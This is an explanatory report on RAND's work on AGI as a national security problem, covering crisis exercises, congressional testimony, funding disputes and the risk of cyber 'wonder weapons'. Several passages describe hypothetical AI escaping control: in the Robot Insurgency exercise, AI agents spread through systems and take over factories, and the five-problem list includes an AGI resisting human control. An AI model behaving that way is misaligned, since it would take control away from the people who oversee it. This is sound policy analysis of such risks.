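# RAND on artificial general intelligence as a national security problem

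## RAND, its AGI programme and the terms of the debate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with human-level or superhuman ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks. RAND, a nonprofit research organization based in Santa Monica, California, has studied since 2023 what AGI would mean for US national security. Its researchers have written about sudden military breakthroughs, bioweapons, machines that escape human control and the risk of war with China. They have also built mathematical models of the race to AGI and rehearsed AI crises with current and former officials. They disagree about what the government should do.

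Most of RAND's funding comes from the federal government, which provided $328 million of its $514 million in receipts in fiscal year 2024, according to the outlet Legis1. But RAND funds its AGI research from operating income and philanthropic gifts.

RAND's AGI researchers often draw on its Cold War work. In the 1950s its analysts studied how a nuclear force could survive a surprise attack and still strike back, since a force that cannot do so invites attack. They also worked on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The prisoner's dilemma came out of RAND in that decade, according to the RAND newsletter *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Two captured partners in crime must each decide whether to betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had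 kept silent. American Heritage describes a special-clearance room for war games in the basement of RAND's offices at the time.

RAND's recent papers on AGI return to Cold War ideas. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from the prisoner's dilemma, with the United States and China as the two prisoners. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out a weakness in the nuclear analogy in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND co-commissioned. Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and outsiders can observe its facilities, whereas civilian and military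 AI are often the same thing.

### From initiative to center

RAND launched its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative in December 2023, with a staff that included technologists, economists, diplomats and philosophers. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, the essay that opened the Initiative's newsletter, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd write that the Initiative set out to answer how the US government should respond to the possible emergence of AGI. They concede that nobody knows when AGI will come or by what technical route, but they treat it as a "technically credible possibility" because assuming otherwise would leave the country with no worked-out ideas if it arrived. That is a good argument for research, which is cheap. It is a weaker argument for expensive or dangerous policies, which also require considering how likely AGI is and how large its effects would be.

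In September 2025 the Initiative was still part of RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. On 22 October, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) reported on one of its crisis exercises in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. By then the Initiative had its own center, the Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence, within RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division. The old name stayed in use alongside the new one.

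Neither the Initiative nor the center holds a single official view. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) described to a Senate subcommittee the five dangers that organize much of this research: wonder weapons, systemic shifts in power, empowered nonexperts, artificial entities with agency, and instability. He noted that the opinions were his and not RAND's. The outside experts in the 2025 collection disagree more sharply. Sarah Kreps argues there that a faster race could make the world more stable by shortening the period in which states guess at each other's progress, while Miles Brundage argues that the speed itself is the danger. By March 2026 the debate had become polarized enough that Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) made the polarization the subject of *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*.

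### What counts as AGI

Some of the disagreement comes from how AGI is defined. Mitre and Predd define it as AI with human-level or superhuman cognition across a wide variety of tasks. Other RAND texts use similar wording but set a higher bar. The RAND newsletter *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) describes AGI as able to perform any intellectual task that humans can. That is far more demanding, since a system that fell short of humans at one task would not qualify, even if it beat them at all the others.

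Several authors instead judge AGI by the work it can do. In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) ask whether AI systems match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work, and find it plausible that such systems will emerge between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) describe AGI as able to substitute for human cognition on most or all tasks that matter to an economy or a military. Substitution is a hard test because a system might outscore every intelligence analyst on written problems and still be unable to take over the job, much of which consists of working out what the problem is and whom to ask about it.

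For their mathematical model, Abraham and colleagues switch to a different definition, in which AGI is a technology that breaks with existing AI and gives whoever has it payoffs materially different from those of current AI. This definition does not involve cognition. It suits a model in which somebody wins a race, and it keeps the mathematics simple. But it assumes that reaching AGI brings a sudden prize, which other RAND authors leave as an open question. The model can therefore be used to explore how states would behave if there were such a prize, but not as evidence that there is one.

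Karl Mueller, a RAND author who writes on deterrence and preventive war, adds self-improvement to the definition of AGI in his chapter of the 2025 collection. His AGI performs a broad range of complex tasks better or more efficiently than humans, and can also improve itself and create new applications without human help. He stresses this last ability because it leads enthusiasts to forecast explosive growth and transformed militaries soon after AGI appears. Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and assumes that major economies and militaries would then need more than a few years to absorb it.

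The related term "superintelligence" does little to clarify what AGI means. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, uses it for AI that performs thousands of functions as well as humans do, or in some cases dramatically better. Such a system would already be AGI under Mitre and Predd's wording. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, avoids the distinction by calling both "advanced AI". The editors of the 2025 collection imposed no definition on their contributors, and found that most had converged on a system that works at or above human level across a general range of tasks, with some degree of autonomy.

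The choice of definition determines what a president could conclude from the statement "China has reached AGI." If AGI means cognitive ability, a Chinese laboratory has a very capable model, which Chinese industry and the Chinese military may or may not be able to use. If AGI means substitution for human work, much of that use is already feasible. If AGI means a change in payoffs, China has already gained the advantage at stake, and there may be little time to respond. The definitions also affect how anyone would find out that AGI had been reached. A laboratory can test a model's abilities before releasing it, whereas substitution shows up gradually in offices and military staffs, and a change in payoffs may be clear only in hindsight.

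RAND has some evidence that this matters in practice. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, ran a crisis exercise six times in which China pursues AGI with a $200 billion program and an American company then says it has achieved it. The players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Those who believed AGI conferred a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. The influence could also run the other way, because a player who already wants to confront China has a reason to prefer a definition that makes AGI a bigger prize.

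### Some terms from the study of war

A first-mover advantage is what a state gains by reaching AGI first rather than second. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949, and its first-mover advantage was whatever it could do in those four years that it could not do afterwards. The advantage therefore has both a size and a duration, which need separate forecasts. For AGI, Abraham and colleagues list influence over technical standards, access to new markets, geopolitical leverage and military superiority as possible gains.

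Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making action look worse than holding back. Mueller follows the standard division into denial and punishment. A government that fears an attack on a large data center can harden the building and keep spare capacity elsewhere so that an attack would achieve little (denial), or threaten to retaliate against whoever attacks (punishment). Mueller adds a third approach, reassurance and reward, such as an agreement to share technology that gives the rival a reason to leave the data center alone. Denial does little against an attack that takes so few resources that even a tiny chance of success makes it worth trying, as some cyberattacks would. Punishment requires knowing who attacked, and sabotage is often hard to trace.

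The security dilemma arises when one state's effort to make itself safer makes its rival less safe, and the rival responds in kind. Abraham and colleagues take the idea from the political scientist Robert Jervis, and note that the dilemma is most severe when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. For example, a country might build an AI system to find flaws in its own computer networks, but the same system can find flaws in other countries' networks. Its neighbors cannot see which use the country intends, so their prudent course is to build one too.

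A state attacks preemptively when it believes an enemy is about to strike first. The textbook case is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, which opened the Six-Day War. A state attacks preventively to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as Israel did when it bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, when no Iraqi attack was imminent. International law allows genuine preemption as self-defense but usually condemns preventive attacks.

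Mueller considers preventive attack the path to war most relevant to the AGI race. A state attacks preventively when its leaders believe a rival is about to pull ahead for good and would rather act while they still can. He therefore gives more weight to what leaders believe about AGI than to how close it really is, because leaders who wrongly expect a rival to become invincible next year have the same motive to strike as leaders who are right.

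### How a Day After AGI exercise works

Smith and colleagues doubt that the US government will deal with AGI mainly through policies it adopts in advance. They think the effects are too uncertain, and that policy is more likely to take shape in response to particular crises. They therefore propose rehearsing such crises in a two-hour exercise that requires no preparation. They adapted the format from an older RAND method called the Day After.

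The game has ten to sixteen players, who usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, where cabinet-level officials work out their advice to the president. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and runs the discussion. Each player speaks for an office, such as State or the Treasury, but does not have to imitate anyone who has held it. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise like the present.

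In the first turn of the Robot Insurgency scenario, for example, an expert briefs the players on a cyberattack that has hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players question the expert, discuss their goals, consider options drawn up by their fictional staffs and decide what to recommend to the president. The story then jumps ahead a week, and the players learn that the attack came from AI agents under nobody's control, which have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They advise the president again, now knowing what their first advice overlooked. Some sessions end with "backcasting", in which the players ask what the government could have done beforehand.

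Notetakers record the whole discussion. RAND analysts then search the notes for the questions that the players' advice depended on, the capabilities the players wished they had, and the "playbooks", or ready-made response plans, that they looked for and did not find.

Rich Girven, writing for the team that runs the exercises, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with roughly 13 players a run and more than 1,400 player hours in total. The number of runs has since reached the hundreds, according to the program's home page, RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. Individual scenarios have also grown. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) drew on ten exercises with 119 participants.

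Such a game is good at showing how people reason under pressure and which plans are missing. In Robot Insurgency, players wanted to shut down compromised machines selectively and believed that the government had no plan for doing so. Such testimony is useful when it comes from someone who has held a senior post in a real administration, but not all of it did. Of the 50 participants in the four Robot Insurgency runs, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run had nine junior analysts, two senior ones and a single government staffer. The reports therefore include think-tank researchers' guesses about how officials think as well as the thinking of officials themselves.

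A game cannot show how likely its scenario is. Robot Insurgency's designers assumed a loss of control over AI because the harm could be very large, while acknowledging that it is unclear how this would happen. The players' alarm at the rogue agents is a response to the script, so it is not evidence that the scenario will occur. Girven accepts this and says the aim is to prepare rather than to predict.

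The exercises also cannot establish whether the players' advice would work. RAND writes the scenario beforehand, so the bad news in the second turn arrives regardless of what the players recommended in the first. Players can also request new capabilities without giving anything up, so their wish lists are long and of little help in deciding what to fund. Smith and colleagues planned to rerun the scenario with some of the requested tools already available to the players, to see whether the tools helped. They also planned to wait until they had many more runs to compare before judging which policies are best.

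## RAND's testimony to Congress and the five-problem paper

RAND's leaders warned Congress about AI before RAND had a program on AGI. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, addressed four congressional committees between February and June 2023. He had worked on technology policy in the White House and directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which develops technology for US intelligence agencies. He spoke about AI in general and did not mention AGI in his February, March or April statements. Jim Mitre, a RAND vice president, gave RAND's testimony on AGI two years later, drawing it from a paper he and Joel Predd had published the month before.

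### What Matheny told Congress

Matheny appeared before the House Intelligence Committee on 28 February with the heads of other research organizations. In his remarks, which RAND published as *RAND President and CEO Presenting to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* (2023), he discussed AI alongside synthetic biology, the design and construction of organisms. He presented biology as the deadlier of the two, because new tools could let a state, a group or a single person build viruses that would kill many millions of people, on purpose or by accident. He expected AI to bring new cyber weapons and disinformation on an unprecedented scale. Eight days later, in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), he told the Senate Homeland Security Committee that AI itself might be used to design advanced biological weapons.

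At each hearing he gave much the same reasons why governments find AI hard to handle. Companies build it, largely outside the reach of national security agencies, and it advances faster than those agencies can change their policies. The people who can judge it work mostly in private industry and have seldom worked on national security. AI also lacks the signs that intelligence analysts use to distinguish harmless projects from dangerous ones. For example, a data center that trains a model to design medicines looks from the outside like one that trains a model to design toxins.

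Matheny testified before the Senate Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity on 19 April. He said in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that he was kept up at night by AI applied to cyber weapons and bioweapons for which no reliable defense exists. He thought the most likely scenario involved models stolen from the United States or built with American chips. FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023) quoted him as saying that technology Americans had developed for benign use could be "stolen and misused by others". If he was right, Washington had unusual leverage, because it could regulate the chips and the laboratories itself.

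Most of the proposals in Matheny's written statement that day use this leverage. He wanted strong export controls on the most advanced AI chips and the equipment that makes them, with licenses for benign uses of chips that could be slowed remotely if necessary. He wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry, to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. His sample thresholds were 1,000 AI chips for a cluster, 10²⁷ bit operations for a training run and 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for a trained model. OpenAI's GPT-3 had already passed the parameter threshold in 2020, with 175 billion. Cloud companies with Pentagon contracts would have to check who their customers were before letting them train large models. AI developers with Pentagon contracts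 would also have to screen customers and protect their models from theft.

He also asked for investment in two long shots: controls built into AI chips to prevent their use in developing large models without safeguards, and general methods for testing an AI system's safety before its release.

He urged the House Intelligence Committee to make AI and synthetic biology higher priorities for intelligence collection, with a strategy for learning about foreign companies and laboratories. He proposed giving hundreds of scientists and engineers from industry security clearances to advise the intelligence agencies, and having the agencies produce formal assessments of worldwide trends. He also wanted the agencies to share classified findings with technologically advanced allies, and to declassify evidence when authoritarian governments broke norms or treaties on technology.

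He gave the Senate Homeland Security Committee eight recommendations, some of which repeated the points about foreign intelligence and outside experts. He suggested that the government consider a regulatory framework for AI and requirements to track where powerful AI hardware goes and how it is used. He recommended that federal buyers require safety measures and techniques such as watermarking, which makes AI-generated text detectable. He also wanted the department's cyber defenders to follow developments in AI, American officials to press for international standards that favored privacy and safety, and the government to spend more on defenses against biological attack.

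Several of these ideas soon became policy. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that invoked the Defense Production Act to make companies report large training runs and computing clusters. The order set the threshold for a training run at 10²⁶ operations, which is close to Matheny's figure if each operation on a 16-bit number counts as 16 bit operations. Companies also had to report how they protected their most powerful models from theft, and the Commerce Department had to propose rules under which American cloud providers would identify foreign customers. The order did not require controls inside chips. Commerce tightened its export controls on AI chips in the same month, though it had introduced them in October 2022, before any of these hearings. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025.

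### The executive order and RAND's donors

In December 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that RAND had recommended some of the order's contents and helped to write it. His sources were an AI researcher and a recording of an internal RAND meeting, according to a summary on the site Best of AI. *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), a Politico newsletter, connected RAND's role to a wider network of groups supported by wealthy backers of effective altruism. Members of that movement try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them consider advanced AI one of the gravest dangers to humanity.

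The opinion site Liberty Nation quotes the researcher accusing RAND of running an "influence operation" because it had been the first to recommend key provisions, when it should have helped the administration carry out its own priorities. But think tanks exist to recommend policies, and Matheny had proposed the reporting requirement in a public hearing six months before the order. The stronger objection is that RAND took part in the drafting out of public view while receiving large sums from a donor with an interest in the subject.

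That donor was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded by the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It first gave RAND $5.5 million for a training program and a research fund, according to *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* from Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023, the month of the executive order. Good Ventures also lists gifts of $2.5 million in April 2024 and $2.5 million in May 2025. A separate gift of $6 million brings the total to $27 million.

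Matheny had discretion over all of this money. Open Philanthropy notes that he assigned the $6 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, which formerly housed the Geopolitics of AGI Initiative. The gifts are a small share of RAND's total receipts but matter more for its AGI research, which relies partly on philanthropy.

RAND responds that donors do not influence its findings. Its spokesman Jeffrey Hiday said its job is to research and analyze critical topics and then share the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). A note to Matheny's testimony lists the safeguards as staff training, screening of projects, mandatory disclosure and publication of who paid for the research.

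These measures can stop a donor from changing a conclusion, but they do less about the choice of what to study and whom to hire. Open Philanthropy explained its first gift partly by its admiration for Matheny's earlier work on technology and security, so it was paying for more research by people whose judgment it already trusted. The gift could increase research on the dangers that worried the donor without any of them changing their minds. Government money can have a similar effect. RAND manages three research centers for the Defense Department, which Matheny was advising senators about in April 2023.

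A 2024 letter to Matheny on the Senate Commerce Committee's website makes a further charge, that RAND had personal and financial ties to AI companies that stood to gain from the order. It cites Matheny's membership of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, and an adjunct post at RAND held by Tasha McCauley, who had just left OpenAI's board. According to Anthropic, Matheny had left the trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. The letter also says that all six recommendations a senior RAND official made to Congress in 2023 appear in the order. These are very unlikely to be the six that Matheny gave the House Intelligence Committee, which concerned spying and the handling of secrets. A complete match would be evidence of influence, though it could also mean that RAND and the White House already agreed. Matheny and Jeff Alstott,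 the founding director of the Technology and Security Policy Center, had both worked on technology in the White House.

The argument continued after the order ended. The Washington Examiner returned to the subject in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, published after Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, told the Examiner that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

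### Mitre's testimony in March 2025

Mitre testified on 25 March 2025 to the subcommittee that had heard Matheny in April 2023. Two senators attended, the Republican chairman Mike Rounds and the Democrat Jacky Rosen. The official record is the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025). The other two witnesses came from Scale AI and Cohere, which supply AI to governments, and both urged the Pentagon to adopt AI faster. Dan Tadross of Scale AI said China led in data, had caught up in algorithms and trailed only in computing power.

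Mitre's opening statement looked further ahead, asking what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million elite programmers. He then went through the five problems. Rounds replied that the country could not slow down because its competitors would overtake it, and asked how to continue without losing sight of the dangers.

Mitre agreed "wholeheartedly" that the United States should stay at the forefront, and he recommended three steps for the government. Its national security staff should understand the current state of the technology, which private companies are developing, so that advances do not surprise them. The military should experiment with it, which requires computing power and access for the people who would use it, and should look for possible paths to a wonder weapon. Officials should also write plans for contingencies such as a loss of control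 or a Chinese breakthrough. These steps would leave the government better prepared but would not slow the race, which Mitre had just named as a danger in its own right.

Rosen asked how Congress could write guardrails without stifling innovation. Mitre's answer focused mainly on measurement. He said companies release models with "no user manual", so the government needs benchmarks that show, for example, whether a new model could help a nonexpert design a transmissible and lethal bioweapon. He left it to the government to decide whether such risks call for regulation. Matheny had gone further in 2023, when he suggested considering a regulatory framework and proposed specific reporting rules.

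Mitre told the senators that greater dependence on AI in weapons brings new vulnerabilities, and that the Pentagon should consider whether it needs kill switches or ways to cut a model off from other systems. He mainly criticized the department for paying too little attention to what AI might be able to do in two to five years. He also said it lacked a regular, secure setting where officials and AI developers could exchange information. Such contact, he said, might help them understand events like the release of DeepSeek, a Chinese model that had surprised many Americans that winter.

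### The argument of the five-problem paper

Mitre and Predd's February 2025 paper, which shares the testimony's title, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, starts its argument by contrasting AI with nuclear physics. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, and within months physicists in several countries could see a path to a bomb. A splitting atom releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and enough of the right uranium will sustain an explosive chain reaction. Mitre and Predd argue that AI has had no equivalent discovery. Researchers have made models much more capable, but nobody can set out the steps from today's models to a decisive weapon.

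The path to the atomic bomb looks clearer in hindsight than it did then. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that such bombs might be possible, but added that they might be too heavy to carry by air. Still, physicists had a theory they could calculate with. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated on paper that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235, not tons. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for AGI, which is the most important difference for a government deciding what to build.

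Mitre and Predd are as unsure about what would follow AGI as about its timing, so they consider it risky to plan for only one future. A government that expects AGI to arrive suddenly, and whoever has it first to win, might move the country's best engineers and most of its AI chips into one secret project. If the benefits instead came slowly, as thousands of businesses and military units learned to use the technology, the project would have taken engineers and chips from where they were needed. A government that planned only for slow adoption would be vulnerable to a sudden breakthrough.

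Mitre and Predd do not try to predict which future will come. They list five problems that a strategy should be able to handle:

1. Wonder weapons: AGI might suddenly give its first owner a decisive military advantage.
2. Systemic shifts: AGI might change the sources of national power, to the benefit of the states that adopt it best.
3. Empowered nonexperts: AGI might coach people without specialist training through the making of weapons of mass destruction.
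4. Artificial entities with agency: an AGI might act independently in the world and resist human control.
5. Instability: the race to AGI, and mistaken beliefs about who is winning it, might lead to war.

Two of the five problems, loss of control and help with biological weapons, are also longstanding concerns of Open Philanthropy, so a skeptic could ask whether donors' interests shaped the list. Defense planners routinely work on the other three. Mitre had spent more than a decade in the Defense Department, where he was executive director of the 2018 National Defense Strategy.

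In a talk in June 2025, Mitre stressed that progress on one of the five problems could make another worse. This is a reason to judge a strategy against all five, since its supporters will tend to focus on the one it solves. In his written testimony, Mitre offered the five problems as criteria for judging how the Pentagon's next National Defense Strategy dealt with AGI.

### Three strategies under the rubric

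The table below illustrates the method by applying the rubric to three strategies from the United States' point of view. It is not a RAND finding. The first is a national crash program to build AGI. The second is a halt, in which all the leading AI powers stop training more capable models and inspect one another's data centers. The third is open release, in which American developers publish their most capable models for anyone to download.

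| Problem | Crash program | Inspected global halt | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | Helps | Helps | Mixed |
| Systemic shifts | Hurts | Mixed | Mixed |
| Empowered nonexperts | Helps | Helps | Hurts |
| Artificial entities | Mixed | Helps | Hurts |
| Instability | Hurts | Mixed | Mixed |

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, endorsed a crash program, calling for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). Such a program would raise the odds that the United States got any wonder weapon first. It would also keep powerful models away from the public and might protect them better from spies. The same paper cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing their models. Matheny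 had the same worry in 2023. If that worry is well founded, a purely commercial effort might end up helping the rival it was meant to beat.

Secrecy is a drawback in the row for systemic shifts, because businesses and military units cannot learn to use what they are not allowed to see. An essay in Lawfare makes this case, contrasting the Manhattan Project with the more open Apollo program and arguing that an attempt to keep knowledge about AGI secret would probably fail and would slow American progress. The mark for artificial entities is mixed because a single project gives the government one place to require tests and shut systems down, but people rushing to finish it have a reason to cut testing short. The clearest drawback is instability, because a government that announces a race for AGI gives its rivals a motive to speed up, or to attack before they fall behind for good.

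A global halt would help most with the problem of controlling AI, because researchers would have time to learn how to control more capable systems before anyone built them. It would also delay wonder weapons that require such systems and prevent future models from helping amateurs build weapons. Existing models would remain in use, so part of the shift in national power would still happen, but the gains from better models would be postponed. The effect on stability would depend on whether governments trusted the inspections. A government that trusted them would have less to fear from its rivals, but one that suspected a hidden data center might fear a sudden breakout more than it had feared an open race.

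These marks depend largely on the halt being global. If the United States halted alone, China could continue, and the mark for wonder weapons would change from "helps" to "hurts". A slogan such as "pause AI" is therefore too vague to score until someone specifies who stops, what they stop and who checks.

Open release eases some of the problems and worsens others. If many countries have the same model, none of them can gain a decisive advantage from that model alone, which makes it harder for the United States and its rivals to surprise each other. American companies could adopt the technology sooner, but so could Chinese ones. Rivals who could inspect each other's models might be less inclined to assume the worst, although they could still build secret systems on top of the published ones. Open release clearly increases the risk that nonexperts will misuse a model, because nobody can recall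 it after people have downloaded it, and users can retrain it to remove its refusals. It also increases the risk of losing control of a model, because although outside researchers could study it and find its flaws, no one could shut down every copy if it proved dangerous.

### What the rubric lacks

The halt has the best marks in the table, with three "helps" and no "hurts", but this assumes that the halt exists and that inspections work. Feasibility is not one of the five problems. Benefits such as cures for diseases and faster economic growth would count only so far as they changed the balance of power between states, so the table does not count the delay of a cure against the halt.

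The rubric also lacks weights and probabilities. A bad mark for empowered nonexperts counts as much as a bad mark for instability, even if one means a local outbreak and the other a nuclear war. In an invented example, a strategy lowers the chance of an attack that would kill a million people from 2 percent to 1 percent, but raises the chance of a war that would kill 50 million from 1 percent to 1.1 percent. The table would show one "helps" and one "hurts", although the strategy prevents 10,000 expected deaths and adds 50,000. Different guesses would reverse the result, and nobody has good grounds for such exact figures for AGI.

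Even if officials agreed on weights and probabilities, they would still need a rule for trade-offs to choose a strategy. One official might minimize expected deaths, while another might reject any strategy with more than a small chance of catastrophe, whatever its average result. Mitre and Predd's warning against fitting a strategy to one future suggests a third rule, to prefer a plan that does tolerably well in many futures over one that does best in the likeliest. But the rubric does not define "tolerably", and what counts as tolerable could differ from one problem to the next.

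Later writing by Predd and others helps somewhat with the trade-offs. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), Matan Chorev and Predd argue that policymakers should debate rival AI strategies now because nobody can know how the technology will develop. Assuming the worst does not settle which problem should come first, because each of the five has its own worst case, and the crash program that guards against a Chinese wonder weapon makes a war over AGI more likely. Predd and colleagues came closer to setting a priority in March 2026. They wrote that to enjoy the benefits of AI, humanity needs arrangements under which people live alongside AI and keep meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability between rival powers to build those arrangements. On that view, a strategy that worsens instability also endangers progress on the other problems, which is a reason to give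 the instability row extra weight.

The lack of weights helps people who disagree about how likely war or loss of control is, because they can still agree that a crash program makes war more likely and then find out where they differ. Some of those differences are about facts. For instance, the crash program's best rating depends on whether AGI could produce a wonder weapon. If it could not, the program would still damage stability, and much of the case for it would disappear.

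## Wonder weapons: a sudden military advantage for whoever is first

A wonder weapon would give its owner a sudden and decisive military advantage. Mitre's example to the Senate was an AI so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's computer defenses that its owner could launch a "splendid first cyber strike", leaving the victim unable to strike back by the same means. He warned that such an advantage could upset the military balance in important regions, help dangerous capabilities spread and speed up the race to AGI.

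In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists four capabilities that enthusiasts expect AGI to provide: military and cyber power that no other state can resist, defenses that would stop even a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools that can manipulate a rival's political system. Economic growth would take years to change the balance of power, but the other three could in principle arrive as finished weapons.

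### From nuclear strikes to cyber strikes

Cold War strategists, among them RAND's Herman Kahn, used the term "splendid first strike" for a nuclear attack that destroys the enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can launch them, leaving the attacker with little to fear. An ordinary first strike leaves the victim some weapons to fire at the attacker's cities. Both superpowers spent heavily to deny each other a splendid first strike, for example by putting missiles on submarines.

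A cyber version would have to disable a country's means of retaliating in cyberspace, which are skilled people, code and secret access to the attacker's networks. Unlike a missile silo, these are not fixed in one place. The victim can copy its code onto a computer with no outside connection, where a remote attacker cannot reach it, so the attacker would do better to find and close the victim's routes into the attacker's networks. In his chapter of the same collection, the Stanford political scientist James Fearon considers a hypothetical AGI that removes every foreign foothold from its owner's networks while disabling the enemy's command, communications and targeting systems. He thinks this could greatly strengthen a conventional attack, at least for a while, but he does not know whether it is realistic, or whether a state could develop it without its adversary finding out.

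Even a perfect cyber strike of Mitre's kind would leave the victim with its bombs and missiles, unless it also disabled the systems that control them. For AGI to give its first owner a decisive advantage over a major power, five things would have to be true:

1. AGI arrives suddenly.
2. It yields a weapon that works.
3. Its owner fields the weapon quickly.
4. Rivals cannot copy, steal or counter it in time.
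5. The advantage holds against nuclear retaliation.

Even if each of these is likely, the conclusion could still be unlikely. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but if each had an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the ones before it were, the chance of all five being true would be about 33 percent. At 50 percent each, it would be about 3 percent.

### How suddenly AGI could arrive

The best reason to expect a sudden arrival is that software is easy to copy. A laboratory that has trained one AI to program at an expert level can run as many copies as its chips allow, so a country could go from none to a great many in days. An AGI that improved itself, as in Mueller's definition, could pull ahead even faster. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, writes in the same collection that decisions by AI companies already shift the competitive balance within weeks and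 months. He forecasts that AI will be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Zweibelson (2026), writing for the Marine Corps University Press, expects AI to exceed human cognition within a decade and, when it does, to disrupt strategic thought immediately and totally.

Past progress has been fast but fairly steady. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, because researchers found more efficient methods. At that rate, a developer whose methods are a year out of date needs nearly three times as much computing power to keep up, and one who is two years behind needs eight times as much. A rich state could make up some of that gap by buying more chips, though this would be expensive.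 The past average does not rule out a sudden jump in the future.

AGI could also surprise a rival even if it arrived gradually. Mueller expects outsiders to have trouble tracking progress toward AGI precisely. A laboratory that kept its best models to itself might advance in small steps for a year, and a foreign government that found out only then would see a single leap.

### A million programmers

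Mitre imagined a company producing a million programmers "at the touch of a button", each as good as the top 1 percent of humans. He thought this could significantly disrupt the balance between offense and defense in cyberspace.

The number is more plausible than it sounds. RAND (2024), a study by Sella Nevo and colleagues on protecting AI models from theft, put the cost of running a leading model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. If each artificial programmer wrote a million tokens a day, a million of them would cost less than $5 million a day. A model as capable as Mitre's might cost several times more to run, but a large state could still afford it if it had enough chips.

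Such a workforce could search the world's software for flaws. In 2026 AI systems were already finding flaws at scale, and patching lagged behind. That year AI also broke a candidate standard for digital signatures, the codes that prove who sent a message or a software update.

A newly found software flaw helps whoever acts on it first, because a defender can repair it for all users and an attacker can exploit it until it is repaired. Defenders benefited when the signature scheme was broken, because it was still a candidate and could be dropped before governments and banks depended on it. If a hostile state had secretly found the same weakness after the scheme became a standard, it might have been able to pass off its own software as a trusted company's.

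The lag in patching favors attackers. A model can search for flaws as fast as its chips allow, but a repair protects a computer only after someone has written, tested and installed it. This was a problem long before AI sped up the search. The RAND study cites the SamSam ransomware, whose makers broke into systems between 2015 and 2018 through flaws identified between 2010 and 2012. Faster discovery without faster repair leaves more known flaws unpatched, so Mitre was right to expect trouble, at least until defenders also automate repairs.

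None of this amounts to a splendid first cyber strike. A flaw in a common program does not give an attacker access to a particular military network, let alone to all the networks through which an enemy could retaliate. The attacker would have to get into those networks unnoticed, stay there and disable them together at the chosen moment. Any intrusion found early would alert the victim. The events of 2026 also provide little evidence about a contest in which only one side has the better AI, which a wonder weapon requires. Fearon points out that if both sides had AGI, each could use it to find and remove the other's intrusions, and the net effect is unclear.

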